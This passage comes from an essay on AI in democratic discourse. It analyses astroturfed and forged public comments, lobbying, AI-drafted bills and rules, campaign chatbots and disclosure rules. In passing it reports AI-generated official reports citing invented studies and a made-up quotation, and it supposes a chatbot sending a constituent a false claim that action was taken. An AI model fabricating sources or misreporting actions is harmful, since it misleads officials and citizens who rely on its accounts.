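None of this required a language model. In the month James's report came out, Farrell and Schneier wrote in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators had caught the fraud because it was fairly crude, and that AI would allow convincing fakes on the same scale.

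### The emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on rules that would have put fees on new gas appliances, starting at $100 for furnaces and $50 for water heaters, and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The rules would not have banned gas appliances. Staff estimated that they would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. In June 2025 the agency's board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

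Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, though most of its items draw fewer than ten comments. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted in Government Technology, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who had hired CiviClick, recalled in a sponsored Campaigns & Elections article, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, that the company had guaranteed results and met its targets early in both rounds of outreach.

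Some of the emails made staff suspicious. One thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own team had drafted. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several came from a single CiviClick address under different names, though a platform that relays messages for willing supporters might do the same. The agency contacted 172 of the people named, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules, later reached four more people, who all denied writing, according to *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a Fast Company article reposted by QOSHE.

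CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that it used AI in this campaign, although the firm sells AI tools for personalising messages. CiviClick says its platform asks supporters questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and writes an email from the answers. Futurism notes that the firm also advertises a message generator that randomises the wording. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency never concluded that AI had written the emails. The claim that AI wrote them, which drew the headlines, therefore has the least evidence of any part of the case.

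Klink did not answer when the Times asked who had paid. He is a partner at the lobbying firm California Strategies, whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, a leading opponent of the rules. This connection does not prove that Sempra paid.

It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders told the Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink wrote that they made "a massive difference in turning the tide", but he was promoting a campaign at the time. He told the Times that the emails were part of a wider effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court, and a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings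 in 2023. About 250 people joined the board's meeting, many of them worried about cost. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so the emails or any of the other pressures could have been decisive.

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked the state's Attorney General and four district attorneys to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Takemura reported in mid-March that no formal investigation had begun. The agency was considering "more aggressive" checks and a secure portal for comments. The episode also helped prompt a California statute on AI and public comment.

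### What five replies can show

The three denials are good evidence that false attribution happened, unless all three people had clicked "send" on a campaign page and forgotten. But five replies are too few to show how often it happened. Three out of five is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%, so a few thousand of the emails could have been false, or nearly all of them.

To estimate a share to within ten percentage points, an agency needs about

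1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96 replies.

Only 2.9% of the people whom the agency contacted replied. At that rate, 96 replies would mean contacting about 3,300 people.

Sending more emails would not solve the other problem, that people who reply may differ from people who don't. Victims of forgery may be angry enough to write back. If they were three times as likely to reply as genuine senders, the three-to-two split would imply a false share of about a third. Victims might also be less likely to reply, because an email about a comment they never sent looks like a scam. If they were a third as likely to reply as genuine senders, the same split would imply a false share of about 82%.

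The agency can avoid guessing about the people who didn't reply by calculating the result twice, first as if all of them were genuine senders and then as if none were. The table shows both results for three checks, assuming in each case that 60% of those who reply deny writing.

| Check | Replies | Replies denying authorship | Possible false share among those contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 172 people, as in the real case | 5 | 3 | 2% to 99% |
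| 3,300 people at the same reply rate | 96 | 58 | 2% to 99% |
| 100 people, whom staff phone or visit until 90 answer | 90 | 54 | 54% to 64% |

The third check is far better with a thirty-third of the contacts. Chance variation in the sample widens its range to roughly 44% to 73%, which is still precise enough to act on. An agency should therefore pick a small random sample and try hard to get a reply from everyone in it. It could also ask the platform for its record of when and how each person agreed to send a message. CiviClick could rebut much of the suspicion by producing these records.

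Even if the board had confirmed that every signature was genuine, it would not have learned what the public thought. The 20,000 emails would mainly have shown that CiviClick has a good database. Clevinger said the firm had approached more than half a million people from that database, so at most about 4% of them sent an email. Those senders would be roughly 0.1% of the district's residents.

### The Bay Area and Washington State

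The evidence of forgery is firmer in a smaller case from northern California. The Bay Area Air District's board received emails demanding studies of the economic impact of its rules, sent for the Common Sense Coalition through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. The Energy and Policy Institute, which monitors the fossil fuel industry, obtained 85 of the emails with a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten were sent in people's names without their consent, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026). One of those people, Anthony Clewis, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter." Ten of 85 is about 12%, and the true share may be higher because that counts only confirmed cases.

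In February 2026, tens of thousands of opponents of a proposed tax on millionaires in Washington State appeared to sign in on the legislature's website before a committee hearing. Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, says it was apparently the first such campaign driven by an AI-backed system. The names included dozens of leaders of three unions that supported the tax, and a state senator, listed twice, who said someone had signed her name without her consent. Signing in takes little more than a name and a position, so the list was misleading because of its false names rather than its wording.

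Officials can sometimes uncover a forgery by writing back. Takemura reports that two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders had not sent them. CiviClick faces questions about that campaign too.

### Take away one feature at a time

Suppose the Mill Lane developer pays a consultant to produce 1,000 emails supporting the 40 homes. Adding features to this campaign one at a time shows what each contributes.

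AI wording alone is not a problem on the deliberative, epistemic or proceduralist account. In a campaign where it is the only feature at issue, 1,000 willing residents answer a few questions, then read and approve the email that the software writes, and each email states that the developer paid. On the deliberative account, the residents have adopted their messages and can be asked about them. On the epistemic account, the officer learns whatever the residents put in their answers, provided she does not mistake one talking point in 1,000 wordings for 1,000 observations. A proceduralist can object only if the campaign crowds out other people's letters, and drawing lots among people instead of letters prevents that.

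Now suppose the consultant uses no AI and openly names the developer, but copies the 1,000 names from a marketing list. This is wrong on all three accounts. An officer who questions an argument reaches someone who never made it. An email that says "my daughter can't afford to live here" is invented evidence about a household's circumstances, which a council can learn only from residents. The proceduralist objection seems to me the most serious. A resident whose letter goes unread loses a hearing, but one whose name is forged has her say used on somebody else's behalf, possibly against her own view. This happened to the union leaders in Washington State.

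*Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, calls the outrage over forged comments overwrought. It accepts that agencies should weed out fake comments but argues that critics misunderstand the purpose of inviting public comments on US rules. The law gives this view some support. Marcum and Paine (2026) note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that nothing in the governing statute requires agencies to consider how many comments they receive. If an agency looks only for good arguments, a forged signature does not make an argument any worse.

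The reply works for a claim about a junction, which an officer can check, but not for personal testimony, which she usually can't. It also assumes that decision-makers ignore how many comments they receive. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which mass comments had little measurable influence on federal rules. But the South Coast board's elected and appointed members vote, and like councillors on a planning committee, they are more likely than agency staff to be swayed by a large volume of emails. Even if nobody read the email, the person whose name was used has a complaint.

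Finally, suppose that the residents are real and willing and write every word themselves, but nobody knows that the developer paid to recruit them. Their opinions are sincere and should count, but their number misleads officials, because the developer chose whom to ask and presumably asked likely supporters. Officials also can't question the developer or allow for its interest. Christiano's public equality requires that neighbours be able to see that money is behind the apparent enthusiasm, and here they can't. Habermas used the term "concealed strategic action" for speech in which someone pretends to seek understanding while secretly steering people towards a result.

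Disclosure would repair most of the harm from hidden sponsorship, since an officer who knows that the developer recruited the 1,000 people can weigh their emails accordingly. It cannot repair false attribution, because an email labeled as having a forged signature would be worthless.

AI matters because, as with the form letters about Mill Lane, it removes the repeated wording that marks a campaign as organised. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Will ChatGPT Break Notice and Comment for Regulations?* quotes a scholarly definition of mass comment campaigns as "identical and near-duplicate comments" that organisations sponsor and their supporters submit. Many such campaigns are honest. Tran and colleagues removed mass comment campaigns from their data by searching for near-duplicates. A generator that randomises the wording of each email would defeat that search, whether or not the supporters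 were real.

### Lobbyists who sign their own work

Most lobbying is open about who is speaking. The letters that South Coast AQMD lists on the heater rules include ones from manufacturers such as Rheem and Rinnai, chambers of commerce, cities, environmental coalitions, and the Southern California Gas Company. If a model drafted any of these, the reader still knew whose position it was and whom to challenge. A lobbyist is a spokesperson in Ludwig's sense, because the lobbyist speaks with the client's permission and the audience knows it.

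There is little evidence on how much lobbyists use AI for such work. The Technology Policy Institute found very little AI text in comments that came mostly from organised interests, but it looked at only one regulator, and a detector would miss AI used only for research.

The main risk with briefs is bulk. Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government proceedings about AI. At equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. A model can now add forty citations to anyone's brief in minutes, so a long reference list no longer shows that somebody read the sources. Tran and colleagues also describe what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture, in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage from the volume of technical material they submit.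 If the Mill Lane developer files 600 pages on junction capacity, the officer may give up before she finds the weak assumption, and the residents will. A council can reasonably set a page limit and ask a named person to vouch for the sources. Honest firms have a lot to lose too, because regulators use what businesses tell them. Mary Nichols, a former state air regulator, argues in an opinion piece carried by ArcaMax that deceit damages this use of business information.

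Lobbyists' draft amendments should meet a stricter standard than residents' letters. Suppose a planning condition requires a developer to build a crossing "before anyone moves in", and the developer's lobbyist sends the council a tidied version that says "within a reasonable time". If a model made the change and the lobbyist missed it, the effect on children walking to school is the same as if someone had planned it. Lobbyists should be able to explain what every clause does, because they are paid for their expertise and the wording they propose would bind other people. A resident may send a letter she can only partly explain, since she is speaking for herself.

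Targeted messages are the hardest of the three to defend. AI makes it easy for the lobbyist to write a different letter to each of 11 councillors, telling one that the homes will be affordable for young families and another that they will raise property values. Although each letter is signed and the sponsor is known, opponents cannot answer arguments they never see, and the councillors may not notice the contradiction. The Bay Area emails also went straight to board members, and outsiders learned their contents only through a records request. If councillors put every lobbying message in the public file before the vote, the lobbyist can still tailor the emphasis to each reader but can no longer tell two of them incompatible things in private.

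## Judge AI-drafted speech and law by officials

A lobbyist can propose the words "within a reasonable time" for the crossing on Mill Lane, but only the council can make them binding. Officials can ignore a bad argument from a resident or a lobbyist, but people have to obey an official's decision even when the argument for it is bad. Officials therefore owe the public reasons that somebody is responsible for, a duty that residents writing to the council do not have.

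### Reasons that somebody owns

Political theorists call part of this duty publicity. *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy* (Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari, 2022) starts from a theory on which administrative and judicial decisions are legitimate only if they serve the lawmakers' aims and rest on reasons that fit those aims and that the public can see. Transparency about the process is not enough, because a council could publish its emails, minutes and the name of its software and still leave residents guessing why it thinks the junction is safe. The philosopher Seth Lazar similarly argues, according to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it.

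These arguments mainly concern systems that help make the decision, such as a model that scores benefit claims without giving reasons. One objection is that human officials hide their motives too. Beckman and colleagues therefore consider what the system replaces, since an opaque score does more damage when it replaces a reasoned decision than when it replaces an official's hunch. They also ask whether the institutions around the system still ensure that someone gives reasons.

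A chatbot that drafts for officials creates a different problem, because its text is full of reasons. Suppose the council approves the 40 homes, and the planning officer asks a chatbot to write the grounds for approval from the file. The chatbot correctly writes that drivers at the new junction will have the visibility that national guidance requires. The thesis *Unowned Reasons* argues that even a perfectly accurate rationale is democratically deficient if it enters a binding decision and nobody is answerable for it. It uses the term "answerability theater" for an office that still signs decisions but can no longer defend what it signs.

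The case for this view is clearer when a resident asks why the council relied on a measurement that the surveyor took from the wrong side of the bend. An officer who weighed the transport assessment can explain her judgement or admit a mistake, but one who only signed the text has to go back to the chatbot for a new defence. The chatbot could have generated an equally fluent defence of a refusal. The public is also entitled to know the reason on which the council acted, so that people can challenge the decision if that reason fails. American courts have applied a version of this rule to federal agencies since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). They judge a decision on the grounds that the agency gave for it, not on better ones that its lawyers offer later.

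Careful checking may not be enough either. The preprint *The Decision No One Authored* (2026) describes officials who can override a system and are accountable for the result, but never judge how the system framed the question. For example, a draft on Mill Lane might present the decision as purely a matter of junction capacity, and the officer could verify every figure in it without thinking about the walk to school. She can guard against this by listing the considerations she thinks are decisive before she opens the draft.

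### "Staff have always drafted what officials sign"

Ministers have never written most of their own letters, and few legislators could draft a tax clause. Anyone who accepts ghostwriting cannot object to AI drafting just because the official did not choose the words.

But a minister who signed a civil servant's explanation without studying it could still rely on the civil servant having understood it, so somebody in the building could answer questions from a court or a committee. If everyone has only skimmed an AI draft, there may be nobody who can answer them. According to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, congressional staff who draft with AI no longer have to "learn the issue as deeply".

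Offices are also short of people who could check AI drafts. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that congressional committees have roughly 40% fewer staff than in 1980, and that the in-house expertise of Congress's research, audit and budget bodies has shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. The shortage makes AI help more valuable but its mistakes harder to catch.

A reasonable standard is that for every reason in a decision and every clause in a law, the office can name a person who can explain it. That person need not be the official who signs. Ana's letter about the locked gate does not have to meet this standard, because it binds nobody.

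### Speeches and campaign messages

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. Critics soon objected, including Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher at Umeå University, who said, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT."

The Swedish prime minister's human advisers are unelected too. If he can give the resulting reasons as his own and defend them in parliament, consulting a chatbot harms the exchange of reasons no more than reading a think tank's paper does. The epistemic worry is stronger, because journalists can find out who an adviser is and what they stand to gain, and different leaders have different advisers, whereas many leaders may consult the same few models. Suvanto and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of British respondents did not support members of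 parliament using AI assistants, but this is evidence about public acceptance, which is a separate matter.

Speeches are public, but some candidates in the 2026 US campaigns have been using bots to hold private text conversations with voters. Javaid (2026) explains in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a human usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over once the voter replies. One supplier, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had signed up roughly 50 by July 2026. It builds its bots from a candidate's website, past remarks and talking points, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Another supplier, Vector Political, told Javaid it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

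Voters may gain something from campaign chatbots, which can answer a question about police reform at midnight, in the voter's own language, within 30 seconds. But these bots are AI delegates. Reading 30,000 conversations at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours, so a campaign can't have adopted every answer. Suppose a bot relying on old remarks tells a voter that the candidate opposes a new tax, but the candidate has since changed position. The voter can't tell that the answer is wrong, and neither journalists nor opponents will see it.

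Voters are also poor judges of whether such an answer is authentic. Researchers at the University of Passau had GPT-4 Turbo answer 119 questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* in the style of the original guests, then showed answers to 948 British citizens (University of Passau, 2026). The participants accepted AI answers as authentic even when the content differed from what the guest had said (Haimerl, 2026). An AI-generated video can be less deceptive than a plausible text. For example, an advertisement by the Texas Senate candidate Ken Paxton showed an obviously fabricated scene of his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat (Deseret News, 2026).

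A campaign that uses a bot should treat its answers as the candidate's own, keep the transcripts, read a random sample and write to voters the bot misinformed. It should also tell voters at the start that they are texting software. Josh Justice, who runs a rival texting company, told Javaid that a disclaimer would help but "defeats the purpose", because campaigns began texting to reach voters personally. But a campaign has no honest reason to want a conversation that persuades only voters who mistake the bot for a volunteer.

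### Replies to constituents

A member of the US House represents about 750,000 people, and many who write get a stock reply. In two experiments published in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch tested replies written with AI as an alternative. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023) describes the design. Participants in the first experiment read four replies to a constituent's message: one a person wrote with AI support, one AI wrote under close human supervision, one AI wrote alone, and either an ordinary human reply or a stock one. They rated whether "the legislator can be trusted", and some of them knew which replies involved AI. Participants showed little trust after stock replies and much more after AI-assisted ones, especially where people were closely involved. The second experiment compared relevant AI replies with irrelevant ones, because the models of the time often went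 off topic.

In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023), Fu, Newman and colleagues asked 120 Americans to act as legislators' staff and answer three emails each. Those who could ask GPT-3 for a complete draft took 8.5 minutes on average, against 16.4 for those who wrote alone. The group with GPT-3 drafts sent 31 of its 120 replies unchanged. Another 1,000 people then rated how helpful and reasonable the replies were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

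| Type of reply | Rating without an AI label | Rating with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft that a person could edit | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| AI alone | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Person alone | 0.57 | No label needed |
| Legislator's stock reply | 0.24 | No label needed |

The effect of the label was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-3 is long obsolete, and current models would presumably do better. A more lasting limitation is that the pretend staff did not work for a real legislative office, so they could not look into anything or report what they had done. The participants seem to have felt the difference, since they were more eager to use the tool for their own email than to have their legislators use it to answer them.

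Later work has paid more attention to the relationship between officials and citizens. Zhang and Nie (2025), in *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, separate a message's clarity from whether the recipient feels respected and heard. They surveyed 220 citizens and 214 civil servants in China, and expected AI editing to improve clarity but have mixed effects on those feelings. Neblo (2025) told a House committee that newsletters, social media posts and automated responses are not satisfying constituents. Unbias the News reports that members of the European Parliament have complained about "robotic replies" from the European Commission.

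Trust ratings measure acceptance, so they cannot show whether an office may reply this way. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) criticises theorists of automated decisions for treating acceptance as legitimacy. Ana's councillor might write back, "Thank you for telling me about the gate. I have asked officers to look into it." A chatbot can write this when nobody has read her letter or asked anyone to do anything. The reply would then be a lie and the gate would stay locked, but the reply would probably still get high trust ratings.

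So the councillor's staff can use AI to word the reply, but a person must first read the letter, and every statement about what the office has done must be true. An office without the time for that can send an automatic acknowledgement that is labeled as automatic. Staff should also think about where they paste Ana's name and her worries about her daughter. One congressional aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer that staff are still not supposed to put constituents' data into AI, but admitted not knowing all the rules.

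### Bills

Nonpartisan lawyers in the House Office of Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into statutory text. Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (August 2026) drew on interviews with eight current and former officials who had worked in or with the office. They described a stream of AI drafts, many full of mistakes, from congressional staff and outside groups. A person who has advised the office said its lawyers spend more time fixing these drafts than they would writing the bills themselves.

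The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* gives examples of the errors. AI drafts cite the wrong statutes and mix up tax credits and tax deductions. A $1,000 credit cuts a household's tax by $1,000, while a $1,000 deduction saves a household taxed at 22% only $220. A bill that defines "state" as the 50 states can shut Washington DC and tribal nations out of a programme.

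Requests to the office have risen less than the word "swamping" suggests. Politico reported a 72% rise, but only for the first 60 days of this Congress compared with the same period of the last one (5,623 against 3,271). Over the first 13 months, the rise was 5.7% (23,239 against 21,979). Without the first 60 days, requests fell by about 6% (17,616 against 18,708). If AI is straining the office, it is probably by making each draft slower to check, and the evidence for that is insiders' accounts. In March 2026 the head of the office told Congress that it expected more work from AI and was "bracing for" it.

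The office was already vulnerable because its lawyers' average experience has fallen by 22% since 2019–20. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) links the problem to a decades-long decline in Congress's ability to make policy through its own institutions.

So far, the lawyers seem to be catching the errors. Politico knew of no bill put to a vote in either chamber that AI had written entirely. A city council may have no such safeguard. In June 2023 Ramiro Rosario, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, used ChatGPT to draft a law that spares residents from paying for stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and he revealed ChatGPT's role only after the bill had become law. Rosario chose the aim and could defend it, so he was clearly the bill's principal. But because he kept ChatGPT's role secret, his colleagues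 had no reason to check for the kinds of mistakes that AI makes.

Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office submitted an amendment summary unedited, with the chatbot's label still in it, according to Raw Story's *Backlash as GOP lawmaker doubles down on using AI on bills* (2026). Luna said that AI had not written the amendment itself and that most staff use AI. That is only a partial defence, because colleagues with hundreds of amendments to vote on may read only the summaries. A false summary could win votes for a clause that members would have rejected.

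AI can also help at an earlier stage. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes how a state legislator named Priestley used a model to compare other states' protections for the data they hold, which led her to a California law. She then contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and introduced a bill based on that law. She could explain where every part of the bill came from.

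The Office of Legislative Counsel's own Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change existing law, is a good model for a drafting tool. When the suite can't place a change with confidence, it returns an error, whereas a chatbot is more likely to guess.

### Rules and official reports

Agencies write far more binding text than legislatures do, and fewer people watch them do it. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. The department's general counsel told staff that it did not need perfect rules and that "good enough" would do. The department writes rules on aircraft and pipelines, where that standard is harder to accept than it might be for a form.

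The news site NOTUS found that a White House commission's May 2025 report on children's health cited studies that did not exist. Some of the references contained traces of ChatGPT. The White House blamed formatting and corrected the report. Later that year Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a review of Australia's welfare compliance system because the review contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a judge. An invented reference does more harm than an ordinary mistake because outsiders use references to test an official's reasons, and an invented one makes a reason look checkable when it is not.

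The share of official text that AI now writes is hard to measure. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran a pilot study of 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese government or party sources. They used Pangram, which cuts a document into passages and estimates the fraction that AI wrote. Documents from 2021, the baseline, scored close to zero. By early 2026 the average fraction was 5% for the American sources and 7% for the Chinese ones. An average of 5% could mean that AI wrote one document in twenty, one-twentieth of every document, or anything in between.

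The highest American score, 10%, was for *Military Review*, an army journal that publishes nonbinding essays on doctrine. The highest Chinese score, 13%, was for the internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules on generative AI.

Pangram found no sign of AI in American documents from the White House science office or the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. The Federal Register result is stronger evidence because its sample was larger. If one document in twenty contained AI text that Pangram could recognise, the science office's 2026 sample of only five documents would include no such documents 77% of the time. The Federal Register's sample of 86 would include none only about 1% of the time.

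Even that sample covered only documents that mention AI, and ended in April 2026. Pangram can miss AI text that people have reworked, and it cannot tell AI drafting from heavy AI editing. Independent evidence of its accuracy in Chinese is limited, and Pangram helped fund the study. Atkinson and O'Bryan sensibly recommend using their method to decide where to look more closely. The method cannot show whether an official understood a rule before signing it, which matters more for legitimacy than the percentage.

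### When AI reads the public's comments

Officials also use models to sort and summarise what the public sends in. There is fairly good evidence that models can do parts of this work accurately. Fan and Yao compared their model's judgements with human readers' on 100 pairs of comments and regulatory requirements. Agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.82 on whether a comment addressed a requirement and about 0.70 on which side the comment took. An agency can therefore trust such a tool more to find the relevant comments than to count supporters and opponents.

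Much less is known about whose comments AI summaries favour, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Of the 786,197 comments in Fan and Yao's full collection, 56.8% consisted only of an attachment. Software that reads just the text box would skip them all, including many from organisations, which often send PDFs. But the models that decided consumer complaints gave slightly more favourable decisions to people who wrote like graduates, and Enríquez and colleagues report that AI summaries tend to underrepresent minority views.

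An office can test its summarizing tool by drawing 50 comments at random and checking whether the main point of each appears in the summary. If all 50 appear, the office can be about 95% confident that the summary misses the main point of fewer than 6% of the comments. It should repeat the test on the groups most at risk, such as people writing in their second language, because a low overall error rate can hide a high one for them. Without some check like this, the councillors who rely on the summary are deferring blindly in Lafont's sense.

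### What each account permits

| Use of AI | Deliberative account | Epistemic account | Proceduralist account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | Acceptable if the speaker can defend the argument | Acceptable, though leaders may share one model's errors | Acceptable |
| Campaign text conversations | Wrong if voters take the bot for a person or the campaign disowns its answers | Useful if accurate, but nobody outside can correct mistakes | Wrong if voters wrongly believe that the candidate's team is listening |
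| Replies to constituents | Acceptable if someone has read the letter | Acceptable if useful facts reach the right official | Acceptable if nobody gets a pretended hearing |
| Bills | A member must defend the aim, and a drafter must explain each clause | Acceptable only after expert checking | Acceptable if members can find out what they are voting on |
| Rules and official reports | Deficient without an owner, even if accurate | Acceptable if accurate, and invented sources disqualify them | Acceptable if people can contest the reasons before someone answerable |
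| Summaries of comments | Good if they lead officials to the comments themselves | Good if officials test them | Acceptable if no group's comments go missing more often |

The proceduralist is stricter about agency rules than about speeches because agencies are unelected. An agency's right to decide depends on following lawmakers' instructions and hearing from the public, and people cannot tell whether it has done either unless someone explains the decision.

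The accounts disagree most about the chatbot's accurate notice for Mill Lane. On the epistemic account, the council can send it. On the deliberative account, it is defective until an official adopts it, and a proceduralist would want residents to have someone they can object to. The officer can easily meet all three demands before the notice goes out by striking out every reason she could not defend at a public meeting. If the remaining reasons are too weak to support the 40 homes, the council has learned that it was about to approve them without knowing why.

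## Derive a disclosure rule from each account

Before publishing a notice, an officer can delete every reason she could not defend, but residents who read it cannot tell whether she did. She has the same difficulty with their letters, because one that a resident thought about for a week may look just like one that nobody read before it was sent. A disclosure rule requires people to state facts that readers cannot get from the text. The facts a council should ask for depend on why it wants public discourse.

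### Four things a rule can ask for

People usually propose a rule that says "disclose AI use", but a council could ask for any of four things:

- **Origin disclosure:** did AI produce the text, or help to?
- **Sponsor disclosure:** who organised or paid for the message?
- **Confirmation:** did the person whose name is on the message agree to it?
- **A named person who answers for the reasons:** whom can readers ask to defend, correct or withdraw them?

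The emails about gas heaters in Southern California show how much the choice of disclosure rule matters. Origin labels would have shown whether CiviClick used AI to write them, but that was the least important question. Sponsor disclosure would have shown the board who was paying, and confirmation would have exposed the forged names. Staff could have challenged the campaign's claims if they had been given a named person there.

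The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises federal agencies on procedure. Its *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) treats the three kinds of comment separately. It invites organisers to submit one text with many signatures, and recommends that people be able to have a comment removed if someone else sent it in their name. Both ideas are still good, but the advice on computer-generated comments is out of date. ACUS defined these as comments whose substance came from software rather than a human, and advised agencies to flag them or store them separately where feasible. That suits a program that posts comments in bulk, but today it would also cover a resident who gave a chatbot one line, read the resulting letter and agreed with all of it.

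Checking that a human is present does not solve the problem either. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, describe campaigns in which an organiser sends supporters an instruction, AI writes each of them a different post, and they publish the posts from their own accounts. LogiVote, a platform for such campaigns, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Every account belongs to a real person, but the campaign deceives its audience about who started the message and whether the people posting it reached their views independently.

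### The deliberative account: adoption and a person who answers

1. Decisions are legitimate when they come from an exchange of reasons among the people they bind.
2. Anyone who gives a reason makes claims that others may challenge, and owes them a response. This is Habermas's view.
3. Readers assume that someone has made those claims. Monti argues that people interpret a text by asking what reasons its author had.
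4. So a person must have adopted the text, and readers must be able to question that person. Monti also asks people who bring AI text into a debate to identify themselves and respond to challenges.
5. If nobody has adopted a text, the readers' assumption is false, and whoever sent it must say that software wrote it. This follows from Monti's argument.
6. If someone has adopted it, the assumption is true, and that person need not mention AI. This last step is an inference that Monti would reject.

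Monti wants disclosure in every case, especially in formal procedures, where the people who speak should correspond to the people the law affects. But Ana, who told the council about the locked gate, is one of those people and is the one speaking, so a label on her letter would not make the correspondence any closer.

In *Something AI Should Tell You*, Fisher (2024) argues that social media platforms should label AI-generated content, but makes an exception that supports the sixth step. Text that someone pastes from ChatGPT into a post as their own becomes part of that person's expression, and respect for free expression gives no reason to label it. The deliberative account needs a stricter test, because people can paste text they have not read. A council should therefore ask senders to confirm that they have read their letters. Some will confirm without reading, but they will at least know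 what they are claiming.

Leaving out AI's role can still mislead people about the speaker. Macquarie University's *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it* compares this with using a spell-checker, which nobody needs to mention except perhaps in a spelling contest. A planning consultation does not test anyone's prose, so Ana misleads nobody about anything that matters. Karsten Wildberger's speech warning children about chatbots is different, because his own use of AI was relevant to the advice. If AI wrote much of the speech, he should have said so.

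### The epistemic account: shared sources

1. Decisions are legitimate at least partly because democratic procedures tend to reach good ones.
2. Officials decide better when they give a repeated claim only the weight that the evidence behind it deserves.
3. Letters that share a source are weaker evidence than the same number of letters that do not.
4. Officials can no longer recognise a shared source from the text, because AI can word every letter differently.
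5. So anyone who knows about a shared source should disclose it. Organisers know what wording they supplied, and residents usually know where they heard a claim.

The conclusion is an inference from work on evidence, not on disclosure. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that shared evidence can mislead many people in the same way. An officer who knows what the letters share can check a template's claim once, then look for what each letter adds.

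In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett asks how much evidence an extra opinion adds. If a student copies a classmate's answer in a logic exam, the two matching answers are no better evidence than one. Barnett's general rule is that agreement adds no evidence if an observer could have predicted it with certainty.

Agreement may add no evidence even when people don't copy each other. Barnett imagines one person who judges a chicken's sex by its head movements and millions who judge by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. When the methods disagree, the millions deserve no more trust than the one. Residents who all ask the same chatbot what is wrong with a junction are in a similar position, although their agreement is not fully predictable because the chatbot's answers vary.

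Barnett was responding to the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who had argued that a copied opinion can carry some weight if the person checked it first. A simple model shows how much. Suppose a campaign's template says that the Mill Lane junction is unsafe, and the officer thinks that campaigns are right about such claims 70% of the time. If ten supporters sign without checking, the probability that the claim is true stays at 70%. Now suppose that each of the ten checks it separately, always signs if it is true, and refuses 10% of the time if it is false. The odds that the claim is true become

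(7/3) × (1/0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 6.7,

which is a probability of about 87%. Ten residents who each judged the junction independently, and were each right 70% of the time, would raise an even chance to more than 99.9%.

The 87% figure is also based on the assumption that everyone the campaign asked agreed to sign. If the campaign asked 1,000 people and ten signed, the officer cannot tell how many refused because they thought the claim was false. Organisers should therefore disclose how many people they approached as well as the wording they supplied.

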